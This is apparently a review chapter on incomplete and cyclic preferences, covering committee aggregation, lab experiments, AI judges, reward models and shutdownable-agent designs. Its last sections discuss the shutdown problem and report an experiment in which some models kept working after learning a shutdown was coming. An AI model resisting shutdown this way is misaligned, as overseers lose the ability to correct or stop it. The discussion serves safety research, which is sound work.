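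Disagreement about the facts therefore changes the contract, but the contract still fills the gaps in Alice and Bob's joint preferences. The robot acts like a single chooser who thinks a hidden coin toss has put it either in the world Alice describes, with her utilities, or in the world Bob describes, with his. But binding agreements matter more here. When the cake turns out to be green, Alice would rather split it, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts work only if people uphold them after losing their bets. They also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

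### Members who are undecided themselves

A committee's preferences may also be incomplete because its members' own preferences are. If each member has a set of utility functions, the committee can still form complete preferences by adding together one function from each set with fixed weights. Danan and colleagues show that this method respects unanimity, but it leaves out the members' other functions.

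Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a condition that prevents this. If no member finds one option at least as good as another, the committee must not do so either. The committee therefore has to keep any gap that all its members share, but not gaps that come only from disagreement between members. They prove that, if all the members' utility functions agree on at least one pair of outcomes, the committee must use some weighted sum for every combination of one function from each member. John and David each have just one utility function, so a single weighted sum of the two is enough.

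Danan proved a related limit for rules that must work for any set of undecided members. If such a rule treats options as tied whenever all the members do, and compares each pair using only the members' utilities for that pair, it must either leave some preferences incomplete or sometimes violate independence. The only exception is a rule that makes the committee always indifferent.

Uncertain beliefs are harder to accommodate. Suppose Ann and Bob both think that the probability of Ann's good state could be anything from 20 to 80 per cent. Neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform, because for each of them the reform is better at some probability in that range. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a committee that always respects such agreements can give weight to both members' goals only if the members share one precise belief. Kurata and Nakamura avoid this result by requiring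 the committee to respect such agreements only where the members have the same goals. The committee's set of beliefs must then include, for every combination of the members' beliefs, some weighted average of them.

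## Do people have incomplete preferences? Direct measurements

Most of the experiments in earlier sections could not detect incomplete preferences, because they made people choose one option from every pair. Suppose someone prefers A+ to A but can't rank either against B, and she picks at random, with equal odds, when she can't rank a pair. She always chooses A+ over A, but she chooses A over B half the time and B over A+ half the time. Her answers will therefore form a cycle a quarter of the time, although her preferences contain none. If she sees the questions again, she will change her answer half the time on each pair that she can't rank, and the true-and-error model will count those changes as errors.

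Luce and Raiffa suggested in 1957 that people often choose intransitively because they force themselves to choose between options they can't compare (quoted in Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, 2022). Gaps in people's preferences are also hard to find in ordinary choice data. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro, 2025) reports a proof by Ribeiro and Daniel Cajueiro that testing whether choices fit some set of preferences becomes computationally hard once those preferences may be incomplete. Experiments can test for incompleteness more directly by letting people decline to choose.

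### Paying to postpone

Danan and Ziegelmeyer, in *Are preferences complete?* (2006), let people put off choosing between a lottery and a sure amount of money. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe the design, a participant could commit to either option at once, with slightly higher prizes, or keep both original options open for a week. This sweetening should lead an indifferent person to commit, because either sweetened option is better than anything she could get by waiting. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete. But someone with complete preferences might also wait if she thought her tastes could change within the week, so the design can distinguish incompleteness from indifference but not from uncertainty about future tastes.

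Costa-Gomes and colleagues used real goods. Students at St Andrews saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets that can be made from five models, which had similar prices but different strengths. One group had to choose a headset from every menu. The other group could postpone choosing for a fee, which was £1 in one experiment and 50p in another. Students paid it only if they won a headset and the draw picked a menu where they had postponed. Of the 154 students who could postpone, 35 per cent did so at least once, and these students postponed at nearly half of their menus.

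An indifferent student could have avoided the fee by picking any of the tied headsets. Curiosity about the products doesn't explain much either. Only students in the first experiment could try the headsets before making their final choice, yet postponement rates did not differ significantly between the first and second experiments. Students may still have wanted time to work out what they liked. Some postponements clearly had nothing to do with comparing options, because 58 students in the first experiment postponed when the menu contained only one headset. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

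### Leaving the choice to chance

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) asked participants 21 questions about two urns, each holding 100 balls that were red or black. Drawing a ball of the participant's chosen colour paid €15. One urn had an unknown mix that stayed the same throughout. The other had a known mix, which went from 100 winning balls to none in steps of five. In each question, a participant could pick either urn or let a fair chance device pick for her for free.

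The steps serve as a sweetening test. Someone who is indifferent between the urns when the known one has 40 winning balls should prefer the known one when it has 45, so she should use the chance device at most once. A chooser with Bewley's range of probabilities may use it several times. For example, if she thinks the unknown urn has between 33 and 47 winning balls, she can't rank it against known urns with 35, 40 or 45.

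Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 of the 55 participants for making plainly inferior choices in the first or last question. Of the remaining 35, 48 per cent used the chance device at least twice. In a separate experiment with a sure €7.50 in place of the unknown urn, only 10 per cent used it that often, so carelessness and an inability to notice small differences are unlikely explanations. Both urns paid the same prize, so attitudes to risk could not have caused the gaps in preferences. Participants were uncertain about probabilities, but the design can't show whether they would have settled on a probability after more thought.

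Some people may simply like to randomise, for example because it protects them against a bad guess about the unknown urn. In a later experiment in Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), participants sometimes had to pay a small amount to use the chance device. Among those who used it repeatedly, half were never willing to pay, as Bewley's model predicts, and about a third always were. If about half of the participants used it repeatedly, as in the earlier experiment, roughly a quarter of all participants behaved as though they had incomplete preferences and no taste for randomising. *Difficult Decisions* uses a mechanism under which even very general kinds of complete preferences can explain only some patterns of choice. Most choices that did not fit subjective expected utility did not fit these preferences either.

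### Answering "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people to compare each of two reference gambles with a set of 25 others. The payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. People could prefer either gamble, call them equal, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences from all the answers except "don't know", then paid each person according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a new question. People therefore had a reason to answer "don't know" only when they meant it.

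In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, about 39 per cent of people answered "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. They distinguished this answer well from a tie. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent called the two equal and fewer than 1 per cent answered "don't know". The design is less good at separating incomplete preferences from uncertainty about one's own tastes. Of those who used the answer, 75 per cent explained that they didn't know which gamble they preferred, but someone who has a ranking and hasn't yet worked it out would say the same. Only 17 per cent said that they didn't know how to compare the gambles.

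Uncertainty about the word of the day was not the main cause of "don't know" answers. Among people who were unsure of their estimate of the probability, 43 per cent answered "don't know" at least once, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. In a version with known probabilities, the figure was 37 per cent. Cettolin and Riedl found few apparent gaps in preferences once they removed the unknown urn, but they counted only people who used the chance device repeatedly, while Nielsen and Rigotti counted anyone who answered "don't know" even once in 50 questions.

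*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) indirectly supports the view that unknown probabilities matter little. It analyses an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three possible states, two of which had unknown probabilities. Everyone had to choose, so gaps in their preferences could appear only as inconsistent choices. People's choices were about as consistent as in a matching experiment with known probabilities, so either the unknown probabilities created few extra gaps or people filled them in consistently.

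### Gaps and cycles in the same people

In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of lotteries, five times each. People could postpone any choice for a fee of 50 pence or 50 cents, payable only if the final draw picked that question. With 75 questions, the expected cost of postponing a choice was less than a penny, so the fee gave an indifferent person only a weak reason to choose at once. People received no new information about the lotteries before the final choice, but they could use the time to think.

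The table compares the three experiments that measured both gaps and inconsistency. In the headset experiment, inconsistency includes choosing one headset over another from one menu and reversing that choice in a different menu.

| Experiment | People with any apparent gap | Questions with an apparent gap | Inconsistency when free not to choose | Inconsistency when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | 35% | about 17% | 29% of people | 43% of people |
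| Nielsen and Rigotti | 39% | 3% | 1.7% of strict preferences | 4.0% of choices |
| Dohmen and Gerasimou | 27% | 2% | 25% of people in round 1, 12% in round 5 | not tested |

People contradicted themselves less when they could postpone choosing, but gaps in their preferences explain only part of the difference. Someone who postpones makes fewer choices and so has fewer chances to be inconsistent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus, which reduced the advantage of being able to postpone from 14 percentage points to 4. In another experiment, with lotteries, being able to postpone made no significant difference overall.

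Nielsen and Rigotti attribute about a third of the intransitive forced choices to gaps and ties. In 29 per cent of the intransitive choices, the person had reported a gap or a tie in one of the same comparisons when free to do so. But that was also true of 22 per cent of the transitive choices, so gaps and ties probably explain much less than a third of the intransitive ones.

The clearest sign that people with incomplete preferences become inconsistent when forced to choose comes from a personality questionnaire that Costa-Gomes and colleagues gave their students. Among the most indecisive third, 47 per cent were fully consistent when forced to choose and 78 per cent when allowed to postpone. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. These percentages are not corrected for the number of choices students made, so they probably exaggerate the effect on indecisive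 students.

Over Dohmen and Gerasimou's five rounds, practice also reduced intransitivity but not gaps. The share of people who violated transitivity halved between the first and last rounds, while the share who postponed at least once stayed at 15 or 16 per cent. Twenty-two people (7 per cent) postponed at the same menu in all five rounds, but nobody repeated a cycle in all five. This comparison somewhat favours gaps, because a repeated cycle requires 15 matching answers and a repeated gap only five, but it is consistent with the low rates of true cycles in earlier experiments.

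Unreported gaps are harder to count. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants reversed 14 per cent of their stated strict preferences when forced to choose between the same gambles. Reversals were most common on the questions that other people most often answered with "don't know". If each reversal reveals a hidden gap, 98 per cent of participants had incomplete preferences. But some reversals may be mistakes, which are also more common on difficult questions, and the participants had reported a preference in each case.

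Dohmen and Gerasimou tested this more directly by showing people the pairs on which their choices in the first and last rounds differed, and asking which lottery they preferred now. Only about 3.5 per cent of the answers were "I don't know", and 71 per cent favoured the more recent choice. Some changes may also reflect ties, since 46 people's choices fitted a single transitive ranking throughout the experiment only if changed answers counted as ties. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people report ties between consumer goods by choosing several at once, and most of them revealed at least one tie.

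### Conflict or closeness?

Under unanimity, gaps in preferences should occur where criteria conflict. If people instead can't tell similar options apart, gaps should occur where the options are close together. Nielsen and Rigotti's results support the first account. Take a committee whose two members both value money in proportion to its amount, but put the chance that the word is a verb at one third and one half respectively. Their reference gamble pays $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. If an alternative pays $10 when the word is not a verb, the members disagree only if its payoff for a verb is between $9 and $10. If it pays $13 when the word is not a verb, they disagree over the whole range from $3 to $7. The range of disagreement widens as the gambles get further apart, and "don't know" answers were also further from this reference gamble than ties were. Their average distance from it,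 measured on a graph of the two payoffs, was 6.3, compared with 4.7 for ties. For the other reference gamble, the distances were 9.2 and 6.0.

Dohmen and Gerasimou's lotteries allow a sharper test. Economists call one lottery less risky than another with the same average payoff if every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser prefers it. This amounts to a unanimous vote by a committee of all such maximisers. The table groups the nine pairs of lotteries in the experiment by whether this committee would be unanimous.

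| Pairs of lotteries | Risk-averse committee | Choices postponed |
|---|---|---|
| One is better for anyone who wants more money (2 pairs) | agrees | 1.0% |
| Equal averages, one less risky (3 pairs) | agrees | 1.0% |
| Equal averages, one almost always less risky (2 pairs) | nearly agrees | 1.4% |
| Equal averages, neither less risky (1 pair) | divided | 3.8% |
| The same pair with every prize half as likely (1 pair) | divided | 12.5% |

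People postponed about 1 per cent of choices even when one lottery was plainly better, so some postponements did not reflect incomplete preferences. The postponement rate rose with disagreement, although the lotteries in each pair had equal average payoffs. Closeness in expected utility could still contribute, because the pair in the fourth row is nearly tied if utility is the square root of the payoff. Under the same utility function, however, one pair in the second row is closer than one in the third (0.09 apart compared with 0.23), and people postponed half as often on the closer pair (13 times compared with 26).

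The last row doesn't fit a unanimous committee of expected utility maximisers. Halving every chance of a prize halves each member's difference in expected utility, which changes nobody's vote, so the committee should be undecided on both pairs or neither. Yet people postponed more than three times as often when the chances were halved, and 20 of the 22 people with a repeated gap had one there. The awkward probabilities, such as 22.5 and 17.5 per cent, and the lower stakes probably made people less willing to work out an answer.

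Violations of transitivity were most common where there was little conflict. Dohmen and Gerasimou tested five triples of lotteries and collected 1,540 sets of answers for each. The triple with the most violations, 136, was the one in which the two lotteries in every pair had the same average payout but one was less risky. People postponed only 48 choices across its three pairs. The triple with the most postponements had 104, and it produced 99 violations. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that some people may have been indifferent among the three lotteries and picked a different one each time.

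## Aggregation rules in composite AI systems

Some AI systems are literally committees. A developer may ask three language models to compare two answers and go by the majority, or train a chatbot on a reward that adds up separate scores for accuracy, safety and style. In both cases, the developer chose the aggregation rule and can inspect the inner voters, which are the models or scores. Other systems are single models that may only behave like committees, and their aggregation rule is as hard to identify as a person's.

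### Six rules and one example

| Rule | What each component supplies | What the system computes | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | a choice in each pair | the number of votes for each option | cycles |
| Weighted sum | a score for each option | each option's total, after weighting | sensitivity to the scales |
| Ordered objectives with tolerances | a score for each option | the winner on the first objective where the difference exceeds the tolerance | cycles |
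| Veto | an approval or an objection | a change, if no component objects | gaps, which a default fills |
| Random selection | a ranking | the choice of one component, drawn at random | choices that vary between occasions |
| Multiplicative pooling | a probability for each option | the product of the probabilities, each raised to a power | one very low probability can outweigh the rest |

Suppose three AI judges score three answers. Answer x gets 3, 1 and 2, y gets 2, 3 and 1, and z gets 1, 2 and 3.

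Majority voting gives the usual cycle of x over y, y over z, and z over x. A leaderboard that compares every answer with one fixed baseline would hide the cycle, but its ranking would depend on the baseline. With x as the baseline, z wins and y loses, so the ranking is z, x, y. With y as the baseline, the ranking is x, y, z, and with z as the baseline, it is y, z, x.

Adding the scores with equal weights ties the three answers at 6 points each. If the first judge marks out of 30 instead of 3, the totals become 33 for x, 24 for y and 15 for z, so x wins even though no judge's ranking has changed. The weights mean little until the developer puts the scores on a common scale.

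With ordered objectives and no tolerance, the first judge decides every pair, and the ranking is x, y, z. If the system instead ignores differences of 1 on every judge's scale, each pair is decided by the one judge whose scores differ by 2, regardless of the order of the judges. The system then prefers y to x, x to z, and z to y, which is the majority cycle in reverse. If only the first judge has a tolerance and the second judge comes next, the cycle disappears and the ranking is y, x, z. Tolerances that a developer could easily regard as minor tuning can therefore change the ranking or produce a cycle.

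Under a veto rule, at least one judge objects to each change, so the system keeps the answer it started with. That answer might be last month's version, the first item in a list or a refusal to answer. With five or more judges, a quota short of unanimity would leave fewer pairs of answers to be settled by the default, but it would allow longer cycles in the system's preferences.

A system that follows a randomly selected judge chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two thirds of the time. These are the same proportions as in a class of students with mixed rankings. Averaging the judges' probabilities has the same effect because, as Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, an average is equivalent to drawing one component at random and following it.

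Multiplicative pooling requires probabilities, and dividing the scores by 6 gives each judge probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The three probabilities for each answer multiply to 1/36, so the pool gives every answer a probability of one third. Suppose the second judge then lowers x from 1/6 to 1/600 and shares the difference between y and z in proportion. With equal powers of one third, x's pooled probability falls to 9 per cent, whereas a simple average would put it at 28 per cent. This rule ranks options by a weighted sum of log probabilities, so it can't produce cycles, but a near-zero probability from one component almost rules that option out.

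### AI models as judges

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two such judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often they beat a fixed baseline. They took three models at a time and had each judge compare the models' answers in pairs, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

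As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive preferences on between 4 and 8.5 per cent of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was between 21 and 23 per cent, whichever models it compared. A judge that chose at random for each pair would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo may have barely distinguished between the answers. Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, explained only part of the non-transitivity.

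When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the instructions, no cycles remained among 20 models, probably because cycles on single instructions were too rare to affect the totals. The choice of baseline still changed the ranking, because the wins were consistent in direction but not in size. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a single score to each was more reliable, and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent. Xu and colleagues also designed a shorter tournament in which a model added to a list of 20 needs about five opponents instead of 19.

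Newer judges also show intransitive preferences. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) had three models judge long answers to questions. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7 per cent of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3 per cent. These rates may not be comparable with those for AlpacaEval, because Jahan and colleagues test a triple only if two of the choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If choices were random, half of such chains would become cycles, compared with a quarter of all triples.

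Each of these judgements was itself a majority vote among three runs of the same model. Such voting reduces cycles if the judge has one ranking and sometimes makes mistakes, but increases them if the judge draws one of several conflicting rankings each time. Suppose the judge follows the ranking x, y, z; y, z, x; or z, x, y with equal probability. If a single run decides each pair, the chance of a cycle is 33 per cent. A majority of three runs chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x with probability 20/27 each, instead of 2/3, which raises the chance of a cycle to 42 per cent. That chance approaches 100 per cent as the number of runs grows. The effect was probably small in this study, because Jahan and colleagues set the models to vary their answers as little as possible.

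Jahan and colleagues scored each answer on nine features, such as coherence, completeness and the use of examples, and combined the scores in a weighted sum, with weights fitted to human choices. The sum picked the answer that people preferred 68 per cent of the time, about as often as the three judges did (69 per cent for GPT-4o and 68 per cent for each of the other two). Whatever caused the cycles in the judges' preferences therefore added little or no accuracy.

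### Does a single model have a single ranking?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that larger language models have more coherent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The chance that a model's preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle fell sharply with scale, to below 1 per cent in the largest models. A utility function with some random noise also fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

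Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models chose more decisively, and took this as a sign that their preferences were becoming more complete. But the models could answer only "A" or "B", so they had to choose even where they lacked a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer that they had an equal preference or that it depended. When asked for stated preferences, individual models gave one of these two answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. Some of these answers may have reflected ties, and "it depends" can simply mean that a question lacks detail. Even so, given these figures, decisiveness under forced choice is poor evidence of completeness. People in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment answered "don't know" far less often, but they were comparing simple gambles for money.

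A version of the sweetening test suggests less coherence. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. When models compared two versions of one outcome, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time. The models then compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model with a single ranking should choose version 5 over a given rival at least as often as it chooses version 4. Across 16 model configurations, this rate rose from version 1 to version 7 without a dip in only 60 per cent of sequences.

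This test is severe because a single small dip makes a sequence fail. Each sequence has six steps, so if dips occurred independently, a pass rate of 60 per cent would mean that about 8 per cent of steps were dips. Mazeika's random triples also combine outcomes that are mostly very different, which makes cycles unlikely. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but a low rate of cycles on easy comparisons doesn't guarantee consistency on close ones.

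Ajayi and colleagues found no clear benefit from scale. With reasoning switched off, the pass rate was 25 per cent for the smallest version of GPT-5.4, 54 per cent for the middle one and 41 per cent for the largest. Reasoning raised these to 58, 74 and 59 per cent. Comparing model sizes is difficult because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones. The models did worst on outcomes about religion and personal freedom and best on outcomes about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training text contains more disagreement about religion and freedom. That would fit with a model having absorbed several conflicting rankings.

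*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that idea on seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, the models compared 50 items in pairs, choosing the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should sacrifice. Each pair appeared in both orders, with random labels and four wordings.

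The test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Any chooser that compares fixed scores with independent noise of the same kind satisfies this condition. Chawla and colleagues estimated how many violations such a chooser would produce by chance, and rejected the hypothesis of a single noisy ranking in nearly all cases. The violations persisted when they kept the wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

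Rejecting this kind of noise doesn't rule out a single ranking. Birnbaum's imaginary chooser, who always ranks the options x, y, z but makes more mistakes when comparing x with z, also violates strong stochastic transitivity. A better reason to consider several rankings is that they often predict new choices better. Chawla and colleagues modeled a chooser who draws one of up to five rankings for each answer and follows it with some noise. They repeatedly fitted the model with a fifth of the pairs left out, then tested it on those pairs. In most cases, the mixture of rankings predicted the missing choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

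The table shows the effective number of rankings. This number is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 3 if three rankings share it equally. An asterisk marks a fit that Chawla and colleagues report as unreliable.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
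| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

Figures near 5 are doubtful even without an asterisk, because the method became less accurate on artificial data with five rankings.

A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main ranking but third in two others with a combined weight of 41 per cent, which looks like confusion about one city. The moral dilemmas are more suggestive of different sets of values, because human choices in the same dilemmas also split into several rankings. The largest human ranking, with 59 per cent of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 per cent, protected law-abiding people of high status. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking,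 which resembled only the larger of these two.

Chawla and colleagues compare such a model to a parliament, but their mixture uses random selection rather than majority voting. They say that models behave "as if" they had several rankings, but don't claim that any internal mechanism corresponds to these rankings. Their largest model had 35 billion parameters, so their results don't contradict Mazeika's finding about the largest models of 2025.

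### Subagents inside a network

Lee and colleagues treat a network as a group of subagents combined by multiplicative pooling. The rule suits language models because they typically score every possible next word and then turn the scores into probabilities. If the scores are a sum of several contributions, the resulting probabilities are exactly a multiplicative pool.

Each subagent in this theory is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. A subagent gains from joining the group if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. Lee and colleagues call a group strictly unanimous if every member gains.

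With only two outcomes, two members can't both gain from pooling their probabilities. The pooled probability of the first outcome lies between the members' own probabilities, so it is higher than one member's and lower than the other's. A member gains from a rise only if its own probability was above one half, and from a fall only if it was below one half. For both to gain, the lower of the two probabilities would have to be above one half and the higher one below it, which is impossible.

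With three outcomes, pooling can raise every subagent's expected utility. Suppose two subagents each give 60 per cent to a shared favourite, almost all of the remaining 40 per cent to their own second choice, and only 1 in 10,000 to the other's second choice. The pool gives the shared favourite 98 per cent and each second choice 1 per cent, and each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.674 to −0.605. Averaging the distributions would leave the shared favourite at 60 per cent but raise each subagent's least likely outcome to 20 per cent, so each one's expected utility would drop to −2.33. Lee and colleagues prove that no group can be strictly unanimous under averaging.

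Unanimity here means that every member benefits from belonging to the group. It gives no member a veto over particular choices, and it leaves no gaps in the group's preferences, because the pool still ranks all outcomes by a weighted sum. The theory also can't identify the subagents in a trained network. For almost any distribution assigned to one subagent, there is another subagent's distribution that makes the product match the network's outputs, so the same outputs fit infinitely many committees. Lee and colleagues use the framework to analyse the "Waluigi effect", in which encouraging a benevolent persona in a language model also strengthens a hostile opposite. They prove that, in their model, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces misbehaviour more than reinforcing the benevolent one alone.

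### Training on preferences that cycle

Developers usually train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer y a score r(y) and sets

probability of choosing x over y = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The model compares fixed scores, so it cannot represent a cycle. For example, two thirds of annotators might prefer x to y, two thirds y to z, and two thirds z to x. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split in every pair. A chatbot trained on these scores therefore cannot learn that people disagree.

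*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models that can represent the cycle. One of them, the General Preference Model, gives each answer a vector instead of a number, and combines two vectors into a score that changes sign when the answers are swapped. In two dimensions, the vectors can be arrows on a circle, and the score for x over y is the sine of the angle from x to y. Three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each answer beats the next with a score of 0.87, which the function σ turns into a probability of 70 per cent.

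The circle has no room for a fourth answer that beats all three, because its arrow would need the others to lie within the same half-turn. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of them, some cycles still leave no room for an overall winner. Their solution adds an ordinary score to the circular part:

preference for x over y = r(x) − r(y) + cyclic part.

A fourth answer with a score 2 points higher now beats the other three, because the cyclic part in the two-dimensional example never exceeds 1. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well such models predict preferences, the combination improved on the older methods by up to 1.23 percentage points with a small Gemma model. A modest gain is to be expected if most preferences in the data are transitive.

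A system that represents a cycle must still choose an output. Several training methods look for a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. In the three-judge example, that means giving each answer with probability one third. If one option beats all the others, it gets all the probability. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to evaluate AI agents. Its method finds a set of winners for each type of task instead of forcing a single ranking on voters who disagree. Following the equilibrium lets a system handle the cycle, but users may get different answers to the same question, which is the main fault of random selection.

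Incomplete preferences need different treatment from intransitive ones. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that an annotator forced to choose between answers she can't compare will look less than fully rational to a system that learns from her choices. They study a robot that can act at once or defer to a person who may switch it off. The robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the person wants and takes her choices to be irrational, so forced choices could weaken human control. *DPO Unchained* (2025) extends a common training method to allow incomparable pairs and abstentions by annotators.

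### Incomplete preferences by design

Most developers consider an AI system defective if it can't rank two options, but Thornley wants to deliberately create one kind of gap in an agent's preferences so that the agent has no reason to resist being shut down.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, give something up to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. Under Thornley's assumptions about rational choice, the agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause it if it prefers what will happen if the button is pressed. If either outcome were slightly improved, an indifferent agent would come to prefer that outcome, but an agent with a gap in its preferences could still prefer neither.

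*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. It can prefer earning £20 to £19 before a given shutdown time, but has no preference between any shorter run and any longer one. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each length is and considers only how well it does given each length. The next table shows an invented case.

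| Action | Earnings if shut down early | Earnings if not | Chance of early shutdown | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | £10 | £20 | 50% | £15 |
| Pay £1 to block the button | £9 | £19 | 10% | £18 |

An agent that maximises expected earnings blocks the button. Thornley's agent leaves it alone because blocking it means earning £1 less, whether the run is short or long. If blocking the button were free, the preferences of Thornley's agent would give it no reason to avoid doing so.

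The gaps could come from a committee of two that decides by unanimity. Both members rank runs of equal length in the same way, but one prefers every longer run to every shorter one, and the other does the reverse. Such a committee would be deadlocked over the two actions in the table, because one member would pay £1 for a longer run, so Thornley needs the further conditions. Wentworth and Lorell also expect committee members to remove gaps like these by making contracts with each other, so a designer would have to make sure that training didn't reward an agent for filling them.

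Training an agent to have these preferences requires a suitable reward. Thorstad discusses the DReST method, which Cullen and colleagues studied in 2026. DReST reduces the reward each time an agent repeats a run length it has chosen recently, so the agent gets the most reward by varying the length at random and performing well at each length.

A sensible agent may not need complete preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that many decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences could be extended to coherent and complete ones. Petersen's theorems show that an agent with incomplete preferences need not be vulnerable to money pumps. Wentworth's objection to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that an agent could determine at the outset whether its shutdown button will be pressed and then stop people from changing this, still applies where the agent loses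 nothing by tampering.

Thorstad also argues that solutions of this kind impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make models perform worse. One plausible reason is that an agent that ignores how long its run will last also has little reason to keep its battery charged, unless the designer counts only button presses as shutdowns. He also doubts that the gaps are necessary. His dog would prefer to eat something it found on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An agent could similarly prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop when asked.

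The evidence that models resist shutdown is mixed. Thorstad cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through maths problems and learned that a shutdown was coming. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept working in 88 to 95 per cent of cases. A plain instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

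Benavoli and colleagues prefer ordered objectives. Their agent puts the shutdown instruction first, so no gain on its task can justify ignoring it. Like Thorstad's dog, the agent gives weight to shutdown only when someone has asked for it. A strict order never produces a cycle, but it may be too strict in practice, because an agent that is uncertain whether its actions will interfere with shutdown must give up any amount of useful work for a tiny reduction in risk. A tolerance, such as ignoring differences of up to half a percentage point in the chance of a successful shutdown, would relieve this but allow Tversky's cycle.

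| Plan | Chance of a successful shutdown | Value of the work |
|---|---|---|
| p | 99.9% | 1 |
| q | 99.5% | 2 |
| r | 99.1% | 3 |

A composite AI system might prefer option q to p and r to q because the work is better, but prefer p to r because p is safer. Someone could then lead it from p to q and from q to r by offering one small compromise at a time, even though it would refuse to move directly from p to r.

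### Identifying the rule a system follows

A developer who wrote the combining code can read the aggregation rule from it, unless the system stacks several rules or a trained model has replaced the original vote. In those cases, the developer has to infer the rule from the system's choices. Options built like x, y and z are the most useful for this because different rules give different results for them.

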